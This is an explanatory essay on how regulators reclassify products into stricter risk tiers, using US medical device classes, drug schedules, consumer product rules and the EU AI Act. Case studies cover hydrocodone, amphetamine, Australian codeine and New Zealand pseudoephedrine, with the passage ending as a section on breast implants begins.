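# How Regulators Move Products into Stricter Risk Categories after Harm Appears, and What That Suggests for AI Companion Chatbots

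## Risk tiers and the legal ways to move a product up

Product-safety laws often sort goods into risk tiers, legal categories that set a maker's duties according to how dangerous lawmakers or regulators judge the product to be. American law classes both tongue depressors and implanted heart valves as medical devices, but a tongue depressor's maker mostly has to register and run a clean factory, while a heart valve's maker has to show, usually with clinical studies, that the valve is safe and works. A single rule for both would either let untested valves into patients or delay tongue depressors for years.

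Regulators sort products into risk tiers early, when they know little about how people will use them, and sometimes a harmful product lands in a low tier or fits none. An upward reclassification is a legal act that moves a product type already on sale into a stricter tier; a down-classification moves it into a less strict one. Regulators have reclassified drugs upward since 1971, and later did the same with medical devices and household goods. The question of whether to do so has now come up for companion chatbots, which are conversational AI systems built or used to sustain a personal relationship with the user.

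A product's tier can determine whether it must be tested before sale, who may buy it, what harm the maker must report and how heavy the penalties are. Few systems use tiers for all four. Medical device classes mostly govern testing, while drug schedules mostly govern access and punishment. Reporting duties often don't depend on the tier. American device makers must report deaths and serious injuries whatever the device's class, and a company that learns its toaster may be dangerous must tell the federal regulator even if no mandatory standard covers toasters.

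### Four tier systems

The American device system dates from the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, need only "general controls" like registration and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, must also meet "special controls" that FDA writes for that type of device, such as a performance standard or a patient registry. Makers of Class III devices, such as heart valves, normally need premarket approval (PMA) before they can sell them. FDA grants this approval based on evidence, usually clinical, that the device is safe and effective.

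Most makers of class II devices take a shorter route, 510(k) clearance, which FDA grants when a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. FDA may never have assessed the safety of that older device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*. Of the devices that makers had listed with FDA in fiscal year 2016, about 63% were exempt from any review before sale, 35% had come through 510(k) and 1% through premarket approval.

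A device type that first appeared after May 28, 1976 starts in class III whatever its risk, according to FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification*. It moves out of class III if FDA finds it equivalent to a lower-class device or directly assigns it to a lower class. Congress let older class III types stay on sale through 510(k) until FDA formally called for premarket approval (PMA) applications. This arrangement covered more than 170 types in the late 1970s, and FDA had still not finished ending it in 2009, so a device could stay in class III for decades without needing premarket approval.

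American law classifies drugs in two ways. First, a drug requires a prescription if people cannot use it safely without a licensed practitioner's supervision. Second, the Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs with a potential for abuse into Schedules I to V. Schedule I is the strictest, the reverse of the numbering for device classes, and covers drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Pharmacists may not refill a Schedule II prescription, but may refill one in Schedule III or IV up to five times in six months. Companies that handle scheduled drugs must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and people who deal in them outside that system face prison.

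Scheduled drugs make up 10% to 11% of prescriptions, according to a DEA figure cited in the Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025). Prescription status also affects scheduling, because the Attorney General must exempt from scheduling any non-narcotic drug that pharmacies may lawfully sell without a prescription.

The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 gave the Consumer Product Safety Commission increasingly strict ways to regulate ordinary household goods, which have no numbered classes. The least regulated products follow either no standard or a voluntary one, typically written by a committee that includes manufacturers. The Commission can issue a mandatory standard, which makes it illegal to sell products that fail it, but it must rely on the voluntary standard if that would adequately reduce the risk and most firms are likely to comply. Its strictest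 option is a ban, for hazards that no feasible standard would control.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bases its risk tiers more on how AI is used than on the technology itself. It bans some practices, including manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products and systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants. The European Commission has limited power to add to that list. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep documentation, provide for human oversight and assess before sale whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For a third category, the Act requires transparency, so people must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine. It imposes almost no duties on other systems.

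Under the Act, reporting depends on the tier. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, and makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to do so. An AI product in a low tier therefore generates less official evidence that might justify moving it up. American device and consumer law mostly avoids this problem.

### How a product moves up

FDA usually changes a device's class by issuing an order. The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* allows this on the basis of "new information." To move a type of device from class II to class III, FDA must explain why general and special controls together cannot give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The device must also support life, be substantially important in preventing impairment of health, or present a potential unreasonable risk. Moving a device from class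 I to class II is easier, because it requires only that general controls be insufficient and that FDA know enough to write special controls that would provide that assurance.

A new type of device goes into class III by default, so a lack of evidence counts against its maker. Once a device is on the market in class II, FDA has to justify moving it up. FDA's *Reclassification* states that the available scientific evidence must show that the existing kinds of control are insufficient. Gaps in that evidence can still help FDA's case, because the statutory definition of class III refers to insufficient information, but the agency must publish a summary of the evidence and defend it.

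FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021) cites court decisions that let the agency treat a fresh look at old data as "new information" if medical science has changed or Congress has given the agency new powers. Whether old or new, the data must count as "valid scientific evidence" and must be public. The requirement that data be public excludes trade secrets and the contents of a pending approval application, even though the best data may be there.

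Until July 2012, FDA had to make these moves by rulemaking. The Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act replaced rulemaking with an administrative order, which FDA can issue after it proposes the order, convenes an expert panel and considers public comments. The panel must meet, but it can do so before or after the proposal. When it wrote this change into its regulations, FDA (2018) confirmed that an order moves every device of the same generic type. Some commenters argued that products within a type can differ and asked FDA to limit orders to devices substantially equivalent to the one at issue, but FDA refused.

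FDA once tried to move a device into a stricter class without the statutory reclassification procedure, and lost in court. In December 2008 it cleared the Collagen Scaffold, a mesh for knee surgery, into class II against its own reviewers' recommendation. After newspaper reports of political pressure and an internal investigation, in March 2011 FDA rescinded the clearance as a mistake, which moved the mesh into class III and took it off the market. Its maker went bankrupt. In *Ivy Sports Medicine, LLC v. Burwell* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that revoking the clearance amounted to reclassifying the device, so FDA should have used the statutory procedure, with notice and a chance to comment. The majority thought this would be a small burden because FDA could still "quickly and readily reclassify a device even with notice and comment."

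Moving a device into a stricter class can be slow even when nobody opposes it. FDA proposed moving surgical staplers for internal use from class I to class II on April 24, 2019. The panel met five weeks later and backed the move unanimously. Every commenter also supported it, though a few objected to particular controls. FDA issued the order on October 8, 2021, almost two and a half years after the proposal. The pandemic may explain part of the delay.

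Moving a drug to a different schedule requires a more demanding procedure, a formal rule with an opportunity for a hearing. The Attorney General, who delegates the work to the DEA, must consider eight factors, including the drug's pattern of abuse, its risk to public health and its capacity to cause dependence. Before adding a drug to the schedules or removing one, the DEA must also get a scientific evaluation from the health department. Under the U.S. Code, that evaluation binds the Attorney General on scientific and medical matters, and if the health department recommends against controlling a drug, the Attorney General cannot control it. Both agencies therefore have to agree before an unscheduled drug can be scheduled this way. The law makes exceptions for treaty obligations and emergencies. In an emergency, the DEA can temporarily place a substance in Schedule I to avoid "an imminent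 hazard to the public safety."

Congress can skip these steps by passing a statute. It put anabolic steroids into Schedule III in 1990. In 2000 it ordered the Attorney General to schedule the sedative GHB, and provided that the drug would count as scheduled if the Attorney General missed the deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances* (2025) notes that formal scheduling generally takes months or years, whereas Congress can act at once and need not apply the criteria that bind the DEA. A bill can still wait years for votes. A legislature can also create a new tier, which the DEA cannot do. That matters most for products that fit the existing categories badly.

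Courts can also move a product to a different tier, usually by deciding which statute covers it. More often, they decide whether someone else's decision to move a product can stand, as with the knee mesh. Their role has grown since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a phrase in a tier's definition means.

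The last route leaves the tiers unchanged. A product's intended use, meaning what the maker says or shows it is for, often decides which category it falls into. An exercise bicycle is a consumer product if it is intended for keeping fit, but a medical device if it is intended for restoring motion to injured joints. A regulator can therefore bring a product under stricter duties without a panel or a new rule, by reading its advertising differently or by starting to consider what customers plainly do with it. In 2014, FDA proposed replacing "for a use" with "intended for a use" in its definitions of class I and class II. Several commenters objected that the change would introduce a subjective test and push devices into higher classes. FDA dropped the new definitions. However, a maker can often undo a move made through intended use by rewriting its claims.

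### Warnings, recalls and bans

An upward reclassification changes the duties for a whole product type from then on. A warning leaves the duties alone and tells doctors or buyers about a danger. A recall corrects or removes particular products, often a single firm's model or batch, and a competitor may go on selling something similar in the same tier. (FDA's recalls also come in classes I, II and III, but there class I is the most serious. A class I recall of a class III device is bad news on both counts.)

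A ban makes it illegal to sell a product, or to sell it for a particular use. For devices, the U.S. Code's *Banned devices* allows a ban only for "substantial deception" or an "unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury." If new labeling could fix the problem, the maker must first get a chance to change the labeling. FDA can make a proposed ban effective immediately when the danger is direct and substantial enough. Since December 2022, it has also had explicit power to ban a device for some intended uses and leave the others lawful.

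In practice, banning a device differs little from moving it to the top tier, class III. A device that enters class III without an approval has to leave the market until its maker gets one, unless FDA allows time for applications, and a maker without good clinical data may never try. The legal difference is that after a reclassification the company can still seek approval with a study, while after a ban it can only ask FDA to lift the ban.

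### Four dates, several lags

Critics who call regulators slow and regulators who deny it often count from different dates. Four dates make the comparison fair: the product's first sale, the first official warning, the formal proposal to move the product into a stricter category, and the day the stricter duties become binding. Between the warning and the proposal there is usually a trigger, the event or finding that led regulators to make a formal proposal in response to harms already reported.

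A hypothetical heated pillow goes on sale in March 2004. After reports of burns, the regulator issues a safety notice in June 2011. A television investigation in 2015 prompts the regulator to propose a stricter tier that September. The final order comes in 2017 but gives manufacturers until January 2019 to comply.

| Counting to January 2019 from | Lag |
|---|---|
| First sale (March 2004) | 14 years 10 months |
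| First official warning (June 2011) | 7 years 7 months |
| Formal proposal (September 2015) | 3 years 4 months |

An injured customer's lawyer would cite the first row and the agency would cite the last, and each is accurate. The count from first sale is the right measure of how long people were exposed, but it overstates the regulator's delay because it includes years in which perhaps nobody could have known about the burns. The count from the proposal leaves out the four years and three months between the safety notice and the proposal, when the regulator knew of the danger but had not started the legal process. Ending the count at the final order in 2017, as press releases tend to, would shorten every row by more than a year.

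## Drugs moved to stricter schedules, from amphetamines in 1971 to codeine in 2018

In 1971 the American government moved amphetamine from Schedule III to Schedule II about six weeks after formally proposing the change. It did the same with hydrocodone painkillers such as Vicodin in 2014, fifteen years after a doctor petitioned for it. Both moves required a health department evaluation and a formal rule, so the procedure alone can't explain why the second took so much longer.

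### Amphetamine

American companies began selling amphetamine in the 1930s. Doctors prescribed it for depression and fatigue, and the armed forces gave it to soldiers in the Second World War and the Korean War. Many soldiers came home dependent on it, according to *Beyond America's War on Drugs*, and dealers sold it illegally at truck stops to drivers who wanted to stay awake. Federal law controlled the drug only loosely until the Drug Abuse Control Amendments of 1965, which limited refills and required sellers to keep records. By the end of the 1960s manufacturers were making billions of tablets a year.

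Under the Controlled Substances Act, which Congress drafted in 1970, a company can make a Schedule II drug only within a quota that the government sets each year. Schedule III drugs had no such limit, and manufacturers lobbied to keep amphetamine tablets there. The Senate voted to put amphetamine in Schedule II, but the committee that reconciled the Senate and House bills put it back in Schedule III, leaving only injectable methamphetamine in the stricter schedule.

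The manufacturers' win lasted less than a year. On May 26, 1971, the Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs, which later became part of the DEA, proposed moving amphetamine and methamphetamine to Schedule II, and the order followed in July. A defendant later challenged the methamphetamine move, but a federal appeals court held in 1991 that the government had followed the proper procedures, according to DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2014), the rule that eventually moved hydrocodone.

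The Bureau then used its new power over production to limit companies in 1972 to roughly a fifth of the amphetamine they had made in 1971. Amphetamine use also fell, but it's hard to say how much the quota contributed, because FDA had narrowed the drug's approved uses in 1970 and many doctors were already turning against it as a diet pill.

Quotas can rise, however. The government bases them on estimates of medical and research need, exports and reserve stocks, and drug makers supply much of the evidence. When the DEA proposed an amphetamine quota for 1996, several companies objected that it was too small, citing their own sales and projections, and the agency raised it. The quota grew many times over during the 1990s as doctors prescribed amphetamine for attention-deficit disorder. Quotas stopped companies from making far more of the drug than patients were using, but they did little to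 limit prescribing.

### Hydrocodone

In 1970, Congress put hydrocodone on its own in Schedule II, and put pills that combined up to 15 milligrams of it with another medicine, such as acetaminophen, in Schedule III. According to the Associated Press's 2011 investigation *Feds resist control for 2nd most abused pain drug*, doctors at the time used hydrocodone mainly to suppress coughs, and scientists knew less about how narcotics work. Equivalent pills with oxycodone, such as Percocet, were in Schedule II all along.

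No company sold single-ingredient hydrocodone in the United States until 2014, so the stricter schedule covered no hydrocodone medicine that patients could buy. The combination pills became the country's most prescribed opioid, with nearly 137 million prescriptions in 2013. Emergency room visits related to non-medical hydrocodone use rose from 19,221 in 2000 to 86,258 in 2009.

Ronald Dougherty, a physician who had run a drug treatment center in Syracuse, New York, petitioned the DEA in 1999 to move hydrocodone combination pills to Schedule II. He told the Associated Press that about 80% of his clinic's patients were on hydrocodone, and that many had become addicted after a doctor prescribed it for a real injury or an operation. The DEA confirmed in April 2000 that it was looking into the petition, but it did not ask the health department for the legally required scientific evaluation until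 July 2004. That year, DEA head Karen Tandy called Vicodin abuse "staggering."

The health department answered in March 2008 that the pills should stay in Schedule III. The DEA could not overrule the department on the science, so it sent more data in 2009 and asked again. Two years later both agencies told the Associated Press that the review was still in its preliminary stages. They refused to release any documents from it, and the DEA had earlier withheld even Dougherty's petition. Abbott, which made Vicodin, and Watson, which made Norco, said neither agency had asked for their views.

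In March 2011, 58 House members introduced a bill to move the pills to a stricter schedule by statute. In 2012 the Senate also favored stricter treatment. Pharmacist groups fought it, and others wanted the agencies to finish their review because agencies could adjust a schedule more easily than Congress could, according to *FDA looks to reassess hydrocodone products*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The law President Obama signed that July left the drug's schedule unchanged but ordered FDA to hold a public meeting and take views on the risks, the benefits and the effects of a move.

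That order started the process. An FDA advisory committee, delayed by Hurricane Sandy, met in January 2013 and voted 19 to 10 for Schedule II. Later that year Janet Woodcock, who headed FDA's drug center, announced that the agency would recommend the move. She said it had grown increasingly concerned about opioid abuse, according to RAPS's *FDA recommends tighter restrictions*. The health department sent its recommendation on December 16, 2013, and the DEA (2014) published its proposal ten weeks later, on February 27. Nobody requested a hearing. The DEA published the final rule on August 22, 2014, and it took effect on October 6.

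Of the fifteen years between the hydrocodone petition and the rule, the DEA spent roughly five before it asked the health department for an evaluation and about another year before it asked again. The department spent about eight years on its two answers. The notice, comments and final rule, which critics usually blame for the delay, took less than eight months. For amphetamine, the department's evaluation can't have taken more than seven months, since Congress passed the Act in October 1970 and the Bureau published its proposal the following May.

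### The eight-factor test

Both agencies had to assess hydrocodone on the same eight factors:

- its actual or relative potential for abuse
- the scientific evidence of its effects
- the state of scientific knowledge about it
- the history and current pattern of its abuse
- the scope, duration and significance of that abuse
- the risk to public health
- its capacity to cause dependence
- whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already on the schedules

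The law doesn't assign weights to the factors or set thresholds for scheduling a drug. To place a drug in Schedule II, the DEA must find that it has a high potential for abuse and an accepted medical use, and that abusing it may lead to severe dependence. Schedule III is for drugs with less potential for abuse than those in Schedules I and II, so the agencies have to compare drugs.

The law also does not define "potential for abuse." The agencies take their criteria from a 1970 House committee report, which listed four signs: people are taking the drug in hazardous amounts, supplies are being diverted from legal channels, people are using the drug without medical advice, or the drug acts so much like a known drug of abuse that the same problems are likely.

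For hydrocodone, the agencies mostly made the comparison with oxycodone. The DEA published these figures with its proposal in the Federal Register (2014):

| Measure | Hydrocodone combinations | Oxycodone products |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits from non-medical use, 2011 | 82,479 | 151,218 |
| Exposures reported to poison centers, 2011 | 30,792 | 19,423 |
| People who had ever used it non-medically, 2012 | 25.6 million | 16 million |
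| Drug cases in forensic laboratories, 2012 | 34,832 | 41,915 |
| Associated deaths in Florida, 2012 | 777 | 1,426 |

The DEA concluded from such counts that Americans abused the two drugs on a similar scale. In 2012 the FDA, which does the health department's scientific work on scheduling, thought it was better to measure emergency visits relative to the amount dispensed. Hydrocodone looks much safer on that measure. It accounted for 136 million of the more than 200 million opioid prescriptions in 2013 (Mezher, 2016, *Dramatic Drop in Hydrocodone Combo Prescriptions After DEA Rescheduling*), but emergency rooms had seen far more visits involving oxycodone.

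FDA also argued that hydrocodone produced effects like those of Schedule II opioids only at oral doses of 15 milligrams or more, and the strongest combination pill then on sale contained 10. *FDA Releases its Briefing Concerning Rescheduling of Hydrocodone Combination Products* (Palmer and Stubbs, 2012) reported the agency's view that there was "insufficient evidence" of a similar potential for abuse. But a person can swallow two pills, and Dougherty had told the Associated Press that abusers just take more of them.

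The advisory committee found the laboratory evidence more persuasive than either set of counts. Sharon Walsh, a University of Kentucky researcher, presented experiments in which volunteers took combination pills of each drug. She found no significant difference between the drugs in how much the volunteers liked them or how far the volunteers' pupils narrowed, a standard sign of an opioid's effect. Many members cited her presentation when they voted, according to Stubbs (2013), in *FDA Advisory Committee Votes 19 to 10 In Favor of Rescheduling*.

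By December 2013 the health department had also changed how it treated the number of prescriptions. In 2012 FDA had measured harm per prescription, which made hydrocodone look safer. Now the department argued that doctors were prescribing hydrocodone on an unprecedented scale, and that this increased the drug's potential for abuse by leaving so many pills available for misuse. Both measures are defensible, since harm per prescription shows how dangerous each prescription is, while total harm shows the burden on the country. The eight factors cover both, because they include "relative" potential for abuse as well as the risk to public health.

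FDA's choice of comparison drug also favored a move to Schedule II. The agency looked for a Schedule III opioid to compare with hydrocodone, but it rejected codeine and was left with oxycodone, a Schedule II drug. The question then became whether hydrocodone was similar enough to oxycodone. When some commenters argued that oxycodone was worse, the DEA replied that the law doesn't require a drug to be more dangerous than others in Schedule II to belong there.

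### Objections to the hydrocodone rule

The DEA received 573 comments on its proposal. About 52% supported it, some with qualifications, and 41% opposed it. Most commenters from the general public supported it. Among pharmacists and pharmacy students, 60% opposed it, as did 32 of the 35 commenters who identified themselves as users of the pills.

Patients objected mostly to losing refills. They would need a new prescription each time, normally written rather than phoned in, and they feared this would mean monthly doctor's visits. Pattie Crossen, a Californian with a degenerative spinal disease, told the Associated Press that each visit to her pain specialist meant a 130-mile round trip and a $40 copayment. In some states, the nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated rural patients could not prescribe Schedule II drugs.

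The DEA answered that a doctor may write several prescriptions at once, covering up to 90 days, and that states decide who may prescribe. Joseph Rannazzisi, the DEA official who argued for the move at the 2013 meeting, acknowledged that many doctors did not use the 90-day option.

Pharmacists objected to the extra paperwork, and some predicted that the rule would backfire because doctors who couldn't authorize refills would write bigger prescriptions so that patients didn't run out, leaving more unused pills in bathroom cabinets. The DEA replied that federal law generally sets no limit on the size of a prescription and that the agency does not regulate medical practice, which does not really address the prediction.

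Makers and distributors said the move would be expensive and might not work. Americans abused oxycodone widely even though it was in Schedule II. Rannazzisi conceded he could not prove otherwise, because "there is no clear evidence until the drug actually gets rescheduled." He argued that tighter control would reduce leakage from pharmacies and warehouses, and that many people start with hydrocodone because it is easy to get and later move to oxycodone or heroin.

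The companies also wanted more time. One distributors' association asked for 12 to 24 months, partly to build vaults, and a manufacturer, a wholesaler and a pharmacy company each asked for six months. The DEA gave them 45 days. It calculated that wholesalers sell through their stock about every 32 days, so 45 days would be enough to clear pills with the old label.

Nursing homes asked for an exemption, arguing that bedridden residents rarely abuse drugs. The DEA was more worried about the staff. It cited an Oklahoma case in which prosecutors charged six nursing home employees with running a ring that diverted 9,000 doses of drugs, 8,400 of them hydrocodone.

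The DEA answered most complaints about cost and inconvenience by saying that it was not allowed to consider them, because a drug's schedule depends on its potential for abuse, its medical use and the dependence it causes. Commenters also proposed keeping the pills in Schedule III and limiting refills, or relying on state databases that track prescriptions. The DEA supported the databases, though it said that a drug that met the criteria for Schedule II could not stay in Schedule III. But the 2012 law had required the health department to ask about the impact of rescheduling, so patients and pharmacists had their best chance of influencing the result at FDA's public meeting, before the DEA had proposed anything.

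### What happened to prescriptions

Rescheduling hydrocodone combination pills could not work through production quotas, as it had for amphetamine, because pure hydrocodone was already in Schedule II and companies needed a quota to make it even for Schedule III pills. Production of the combination pills grew from 15,359 kilograms in 1998 to 63,338 in 2012 despite the quotas. Any effect of the 2014 rule would have to come from changes in what doctors, pharmacies and patients did.

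Christopher Jones of the health department and two FDA officials, Peter Lurie and Douglas Throckmorton, studied a national database of pharmacy dispensing for the 36 months before the rule took effect and the 12 months after. Prescriptions for hydrocodone combinations fell 22% and tablets fell 16% from the year before the move to the year after, according to *More Restrictive DEA Scheduling of Hydrocodone Combination Products Substantially Reduced the Number*, a physician's commentary on the study (Walley, 2016). Prescribing had already been falling slowly. Lurie said in an FDA interview that after adjusting for that trend, the drop was 17% in prescriptions and 13% in tablets. That is 21 million fewer prescriptions and 905 million fewer tablets in one year.

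The study had no comparison group, since the rule covered the whole country at once, and its researchers worked for agencies that had recommended the move. But the evidence is consistent with the rule having caused the drop, which came when the rule took effect, with lost refills accounting for 73.7% of it. Surgeons' prescriptions fell by 38.4% and primary care doctors' by 22.9%, according to The Hospitalist. *Decline in opioid prescribing after federal rescheduling of hydrocodone products*, which followed 9.2 million commercially insured patients, reported that hydrocodone prescribing fell by 26% between June 2013 and June 2015. That figure covers two years and includes the decline already under way, so it should be larger than the first study's.

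The pharmacists' prediction about bigger prescriptions may have been partly right. The number of tablets fell by less than the number of prescriptions, so the average prescription grew by between 5% and 8%. Doctors may have written larger prescriptions to make up for the lost refills, or refills may have been smaller to begin with. In either case, the total number of tablets still fell.

*U.S. Pharmacist Opinions Regarding the Rescheduling of Hydrocodone Combination Products* (Covvey, Pfalzgraf and Cohron, 2015) reports a survey of pharmacists in three states about six months after the rescheduling. More than three-quarters reported a heavier workload, and respondents were only weakly positive about whether the rule was achieving its aims. The survey is weak evidence about pharmacists in general because it drew 56 complete responses from a convenience sample.

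### Substitution

A stricter schedule does less good if doctors prescribe something else instead. Prescriptions for other opioid combinations rose by 4.9% in the year after hydrocodone moved to a stricter schedule. Lurie estimated that, after adjusting for earlier trends, Americans filled 14 million (6%) fewer opioid prescriptions of all kinds and received 750 million (5%) fewer tablets. If hydrocodone prescriptions fell by 21 million, other opioids replaced about a third of the lost prescriptions and about a sixth of the lost tablets.

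Those averages cover very different groups of patients. Among older women with early-stage breast cancer, the share using hydrocodone fell from about 55% to nearly 40% after the change, while the share using other opioids rose from about 43% to 50%, according to *Effects of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pain Management Practices*. Use of tramadol, an opioid in the less strict Schedule IV, rose the most. The change therefore had the unintended effect of moving some of these patients to a drug with fewer controls.

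This switch may have been temporary. *Hydrocodone Rescheduling and Opioid Prescribing Disparities in Breast Cancer Patients* found that use of other opioids jumped when the rule took effect and then tapered off. Hydrocodone use dropped sharply at the same time, then kept declining at about its old rate. The rule had no statistically significant effect on long-term hydrocodone use, the kind most likely to involve dependence. *Impact of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pharmaceutical Pain Management* found no significant immediate change among lung cancer patients near the end of life, only a steady decline in all opioids over the whole period. That may reassure people who feared that dying patients would suddenly lose their pain relief.

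None of this work shows whether fewer people became addicted or died. Lurie said that he and his colleagues had not measured abuse, addiction or overdose, or whether patients were going without relief they needed. National death counts can't settle the question either, because American opioid deaths kept rising after 2014 mostly as a result of heroin and illegally made fentanyl. Several commenters had warned the DEA that the move would push people toward street drugs. The DEA replied that Schedule II drugs were readily available to legitimate patients, which is true but doesn't address people who were getting the pills without a prescription.

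### Codeine in Australia

The Australian evidence on codeine includes a measure of harm, which the American studies lack. Australians could buy low-dose codeine, mixed with paracetamol (acetaminophen) or ibuprofen, from a pharmacy without a prescription. According to *Dental opioid prescribing rates after the up-scheduling of codeine in Australia*, 56% of codeine painkillers were bought that way in 2013.

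Much of the damage came from ibuprofen, the other ingredient in the tablets. People who became dependent on codeine kept taking more tablets, and the extra ibuprofen could cause stomach bleeding, kidney failure and dangerously low potassium. *Impact of Removing Nonprescription Codeine in Australia* also notes that there was little evidence that such a small dose of codeine improved pain relief. Ending nonprescription sales therefore took less benefit away from patients than the DEA's restrictions on hydrocodone, which many patients needed.

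In 2010 Australia confined over-the-counter codeine products to sale by a pharmacist and limited pack sizes. In 2015 the medicines regulator proposed making them prescription-only. The pharmacy owners' association argued instead for a real-time database of purchases, which would let pharmacists spot people buying too much. In December 2016 the regulator made its final decision to require prescriptions from February 1, 2018, which gave pharmacies and patients time to prepare.

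*Over-the-Counter Drug Misuse and Dependence*, a public health ethics paper that draws on earlier studies, reports that calls to poison centers fell by 50.8% and hospitalizations by 53% after Australia moved codeine to a stricter schedule in 2018. It also reports that use of other drugs that cause dependence did not rise. These drops are far larger than the fall in American hydrocodone prescriptions. One likely reason is that Australia closed off the main source of supply, whereas American patients could still get hydrocodone from the same doctors.

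Some Australians probably did go to a doctor for codeine instead. *Impact of codeine rescheduling on prescribing of codeine and other opioids* used a large set of general practice records covering two years on either side of the rescheduling, and found that 65,165 people were prescribed codeine only afterwards. Some of them had presumably bought it over the counter before, though others must have been new patients with new pain. Opioid prescribing in these practices had already been falling before February 2018, by about two patients in every 10,000 each month.

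Sales figures suggested that Australians were also buying more plain paracetamol and ibuprofen, which would be a fairly harmless substitution unless people took too much. But *The impact of codeine rescheduling on non-opioid analgesic use*, which followed regular codeine users, found that they were taking significantly lower doses of both drugs 12 months after the change than before it. Both findings can be true, since most buyers of painkillers are not regular codeine users. The paper also cites a global review which found that moving a medicine to a stricter schedule can reduce its use, but that people commonly turn to other substances, so Australia may have done better than most countries.

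### Pseudoephedrine in New Zealand

New Zealand moved pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that pharmacies used to sell in cold and flu remedies, to a stricter class and later moved it back. The government acted because gangs bought or stole the tablets to make methamphetamine. John Key, then prime minister, announced a plan in 2009 to end over-the-counter sales, and the change took effect two years later, according to RNZ (2024). It made pseudoephedrine prescription-only and put it in Class B2 of the country's drug law, where classes run from A, the most harmful, to C. Newstalk ZB's *Hawke's Bay pharmacies safety concerns as pseudoephedrine makes comeback* reported that suburban pharmacies worried about a growing number of burglaries had welcomed the ban.

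The ban made the tablets harder to get for everyone with a cold, and it helped only if gangs still needed them to make methamphetamine. By the early 2020s most of New Zealand's methamphetamine was arriving ready-made from abroad, which weakened the case for the ban. Supporters of bringing the medicine back also pointed out that Australians, Canadians, Britons and Americans could still buy it. After the 2023 election David Seymour, whose ACT party had campaigned for its return, became the minister responsible.

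The reversal was quick. The Ministry of Health's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2024), dated January 12, analyzed moving pseudoephedrine down to Class C3, which would let pharmacies sell it without a prescription. In February, 1News' *Pseudoephedrine back on shelves* (2024) reported that it was expected to return in 2025. But the New Zealand Parliament's *Misuse of Drugs (Pseudoephedrine) Amendment Act 2024* (2024) received royal assent on April 11 and came into force the next day. Lynch's *Pseudoephedrine now back on New Zealand shelves* (2024) reported that pharmacies were restocking by May 21. Some pharmacists in Hawke's Bay were again worried about safety, and each pharmacy could choose whether to stock it.

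### The dates compared

| Drug | First sale | First official warning | Formal proposal | Stricter duties bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphetamine, United States | 1930s | 1965 at the latest | May 26, 1971 | July 1971 |
| Hydrocodone combinations, United States | Before 1970 | 2004 at the latest | February 27, 2014 | October 6, 2014 |
| Low-dose codeine, Australia | Well before 2010 | 2010 at the latest | 2015 | February 1, 2018 |
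| Pseudoephedrine, New Zealand | Well before 2009 | 2009 at the latest | 2009 | 2011 |

The warning dates are the least certain in the table. They are based on the 1965 law for amphetamine, Tandy's remark for hydrocodone, the first tightening of sales for codeine, and, for pseudoephedrine, Key's announcement, which was also the proposal. If doctors or pharmacists received an earlier notice about any of these drugs, the lag for that drug would be longer.

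Hydrocodone took at least nine years to get from warning to proposal, and amphetamine took about six. After the proposal, the two American moves took between six weeks and about seven months. Codeine took more than two years, partly because the Australian regulator chose to give more than a year's notice, whereas the DEA allowed 45 days.

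## Breast and hip implants in the United States and Europe, 1976 to 2026

In 1987, American regulators put metal-on-metal hip joints in class III, the strictest tier for devices, and in 1988 they added breast implants. FDA did not require evidence of safety and effectiveness from makers of silicone breast implants until 1991, or from makers of the hips until 2016. By contrast, when amphetamine and hydrocodone moved to a stricter schedule, the added duties took effect within weeks.

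### Devices already on sale in 1976

The 1976 device law temporarily exempted older types of class III devices from premarket approval so that surgeons could keep using them while makers ran studies. FDA was to end the exemption one device type at a time. Because the exemption alone would have shielded existing makers from competition, Congress also let competitors sell new versions through 510(k) clearance.

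Each new version could then serve as the comparison for the next. *Medical Devices* (2009), a Government Accountability Office report, gives the example of a device submitted in 2008 that might be matched against the 20th version of something sold before 1976. The Congressional Research Service reported that in the law's first ten years, more than 80% of new class III devices reached the market as equivalents of earlier devices. Few devices were permanent implants in 1976, and Congress had meant 510(k) for things like surgical gloves and hearing aids.

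FDA had little reason to hurry, because reviewing an approval application cost it about $870,000, against $18,200 for a 510(k) submission, by its own estimate for 2005. In 1990 Congress ordered it to decide by December 1, 1995 whether each remaining device type belonged in class III, and then to set a schedule for requiring approval applications. FDA's 1994 plan covered 117 types. FDA identified 15 of them, including metal-on-metal hips, as posing an unreasonably high risk to public health, but it set no dates for finishing.

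GAO found that by October 2008 FDA had moved 45 of the 117 types to a lower class and required approval applications for 53. The other 19 were still in class III and still eligible for 510(k), including four of the 15 most worrying. In fiscal years 2003 to 2007, FDA reviewed 342 class III submissions through 510(k) and cleared 228 of them, covering 24 device types. FDA's databases listed 66% of the 228 as implantable, life-sustaining or a significant risk to patients, compared with 25% of the class II devices it cleared. The health department agreed that FDA should finish this work, but gave no date. FDA later aimed for the spring of 2015, missed that date too, and finished in December 2019, according to GAO.

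It's hard to say how much harm the lighter review did overall. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012) reviewed 20 studies of American and European device regulation. One found that 80 of 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 involved devices with 510(k) clearance, and that 13 of those devices were class III. But cleared devices vastly outnumber approved ones, and another study found recalls for 0.16% of cleared devices against 0.85% of approved ones. That comparison favors cleared devices, because approved devices are usually more dangerous to begin with. The histories of particular devices are more informative than these overall figures.

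### Silicone breast implants

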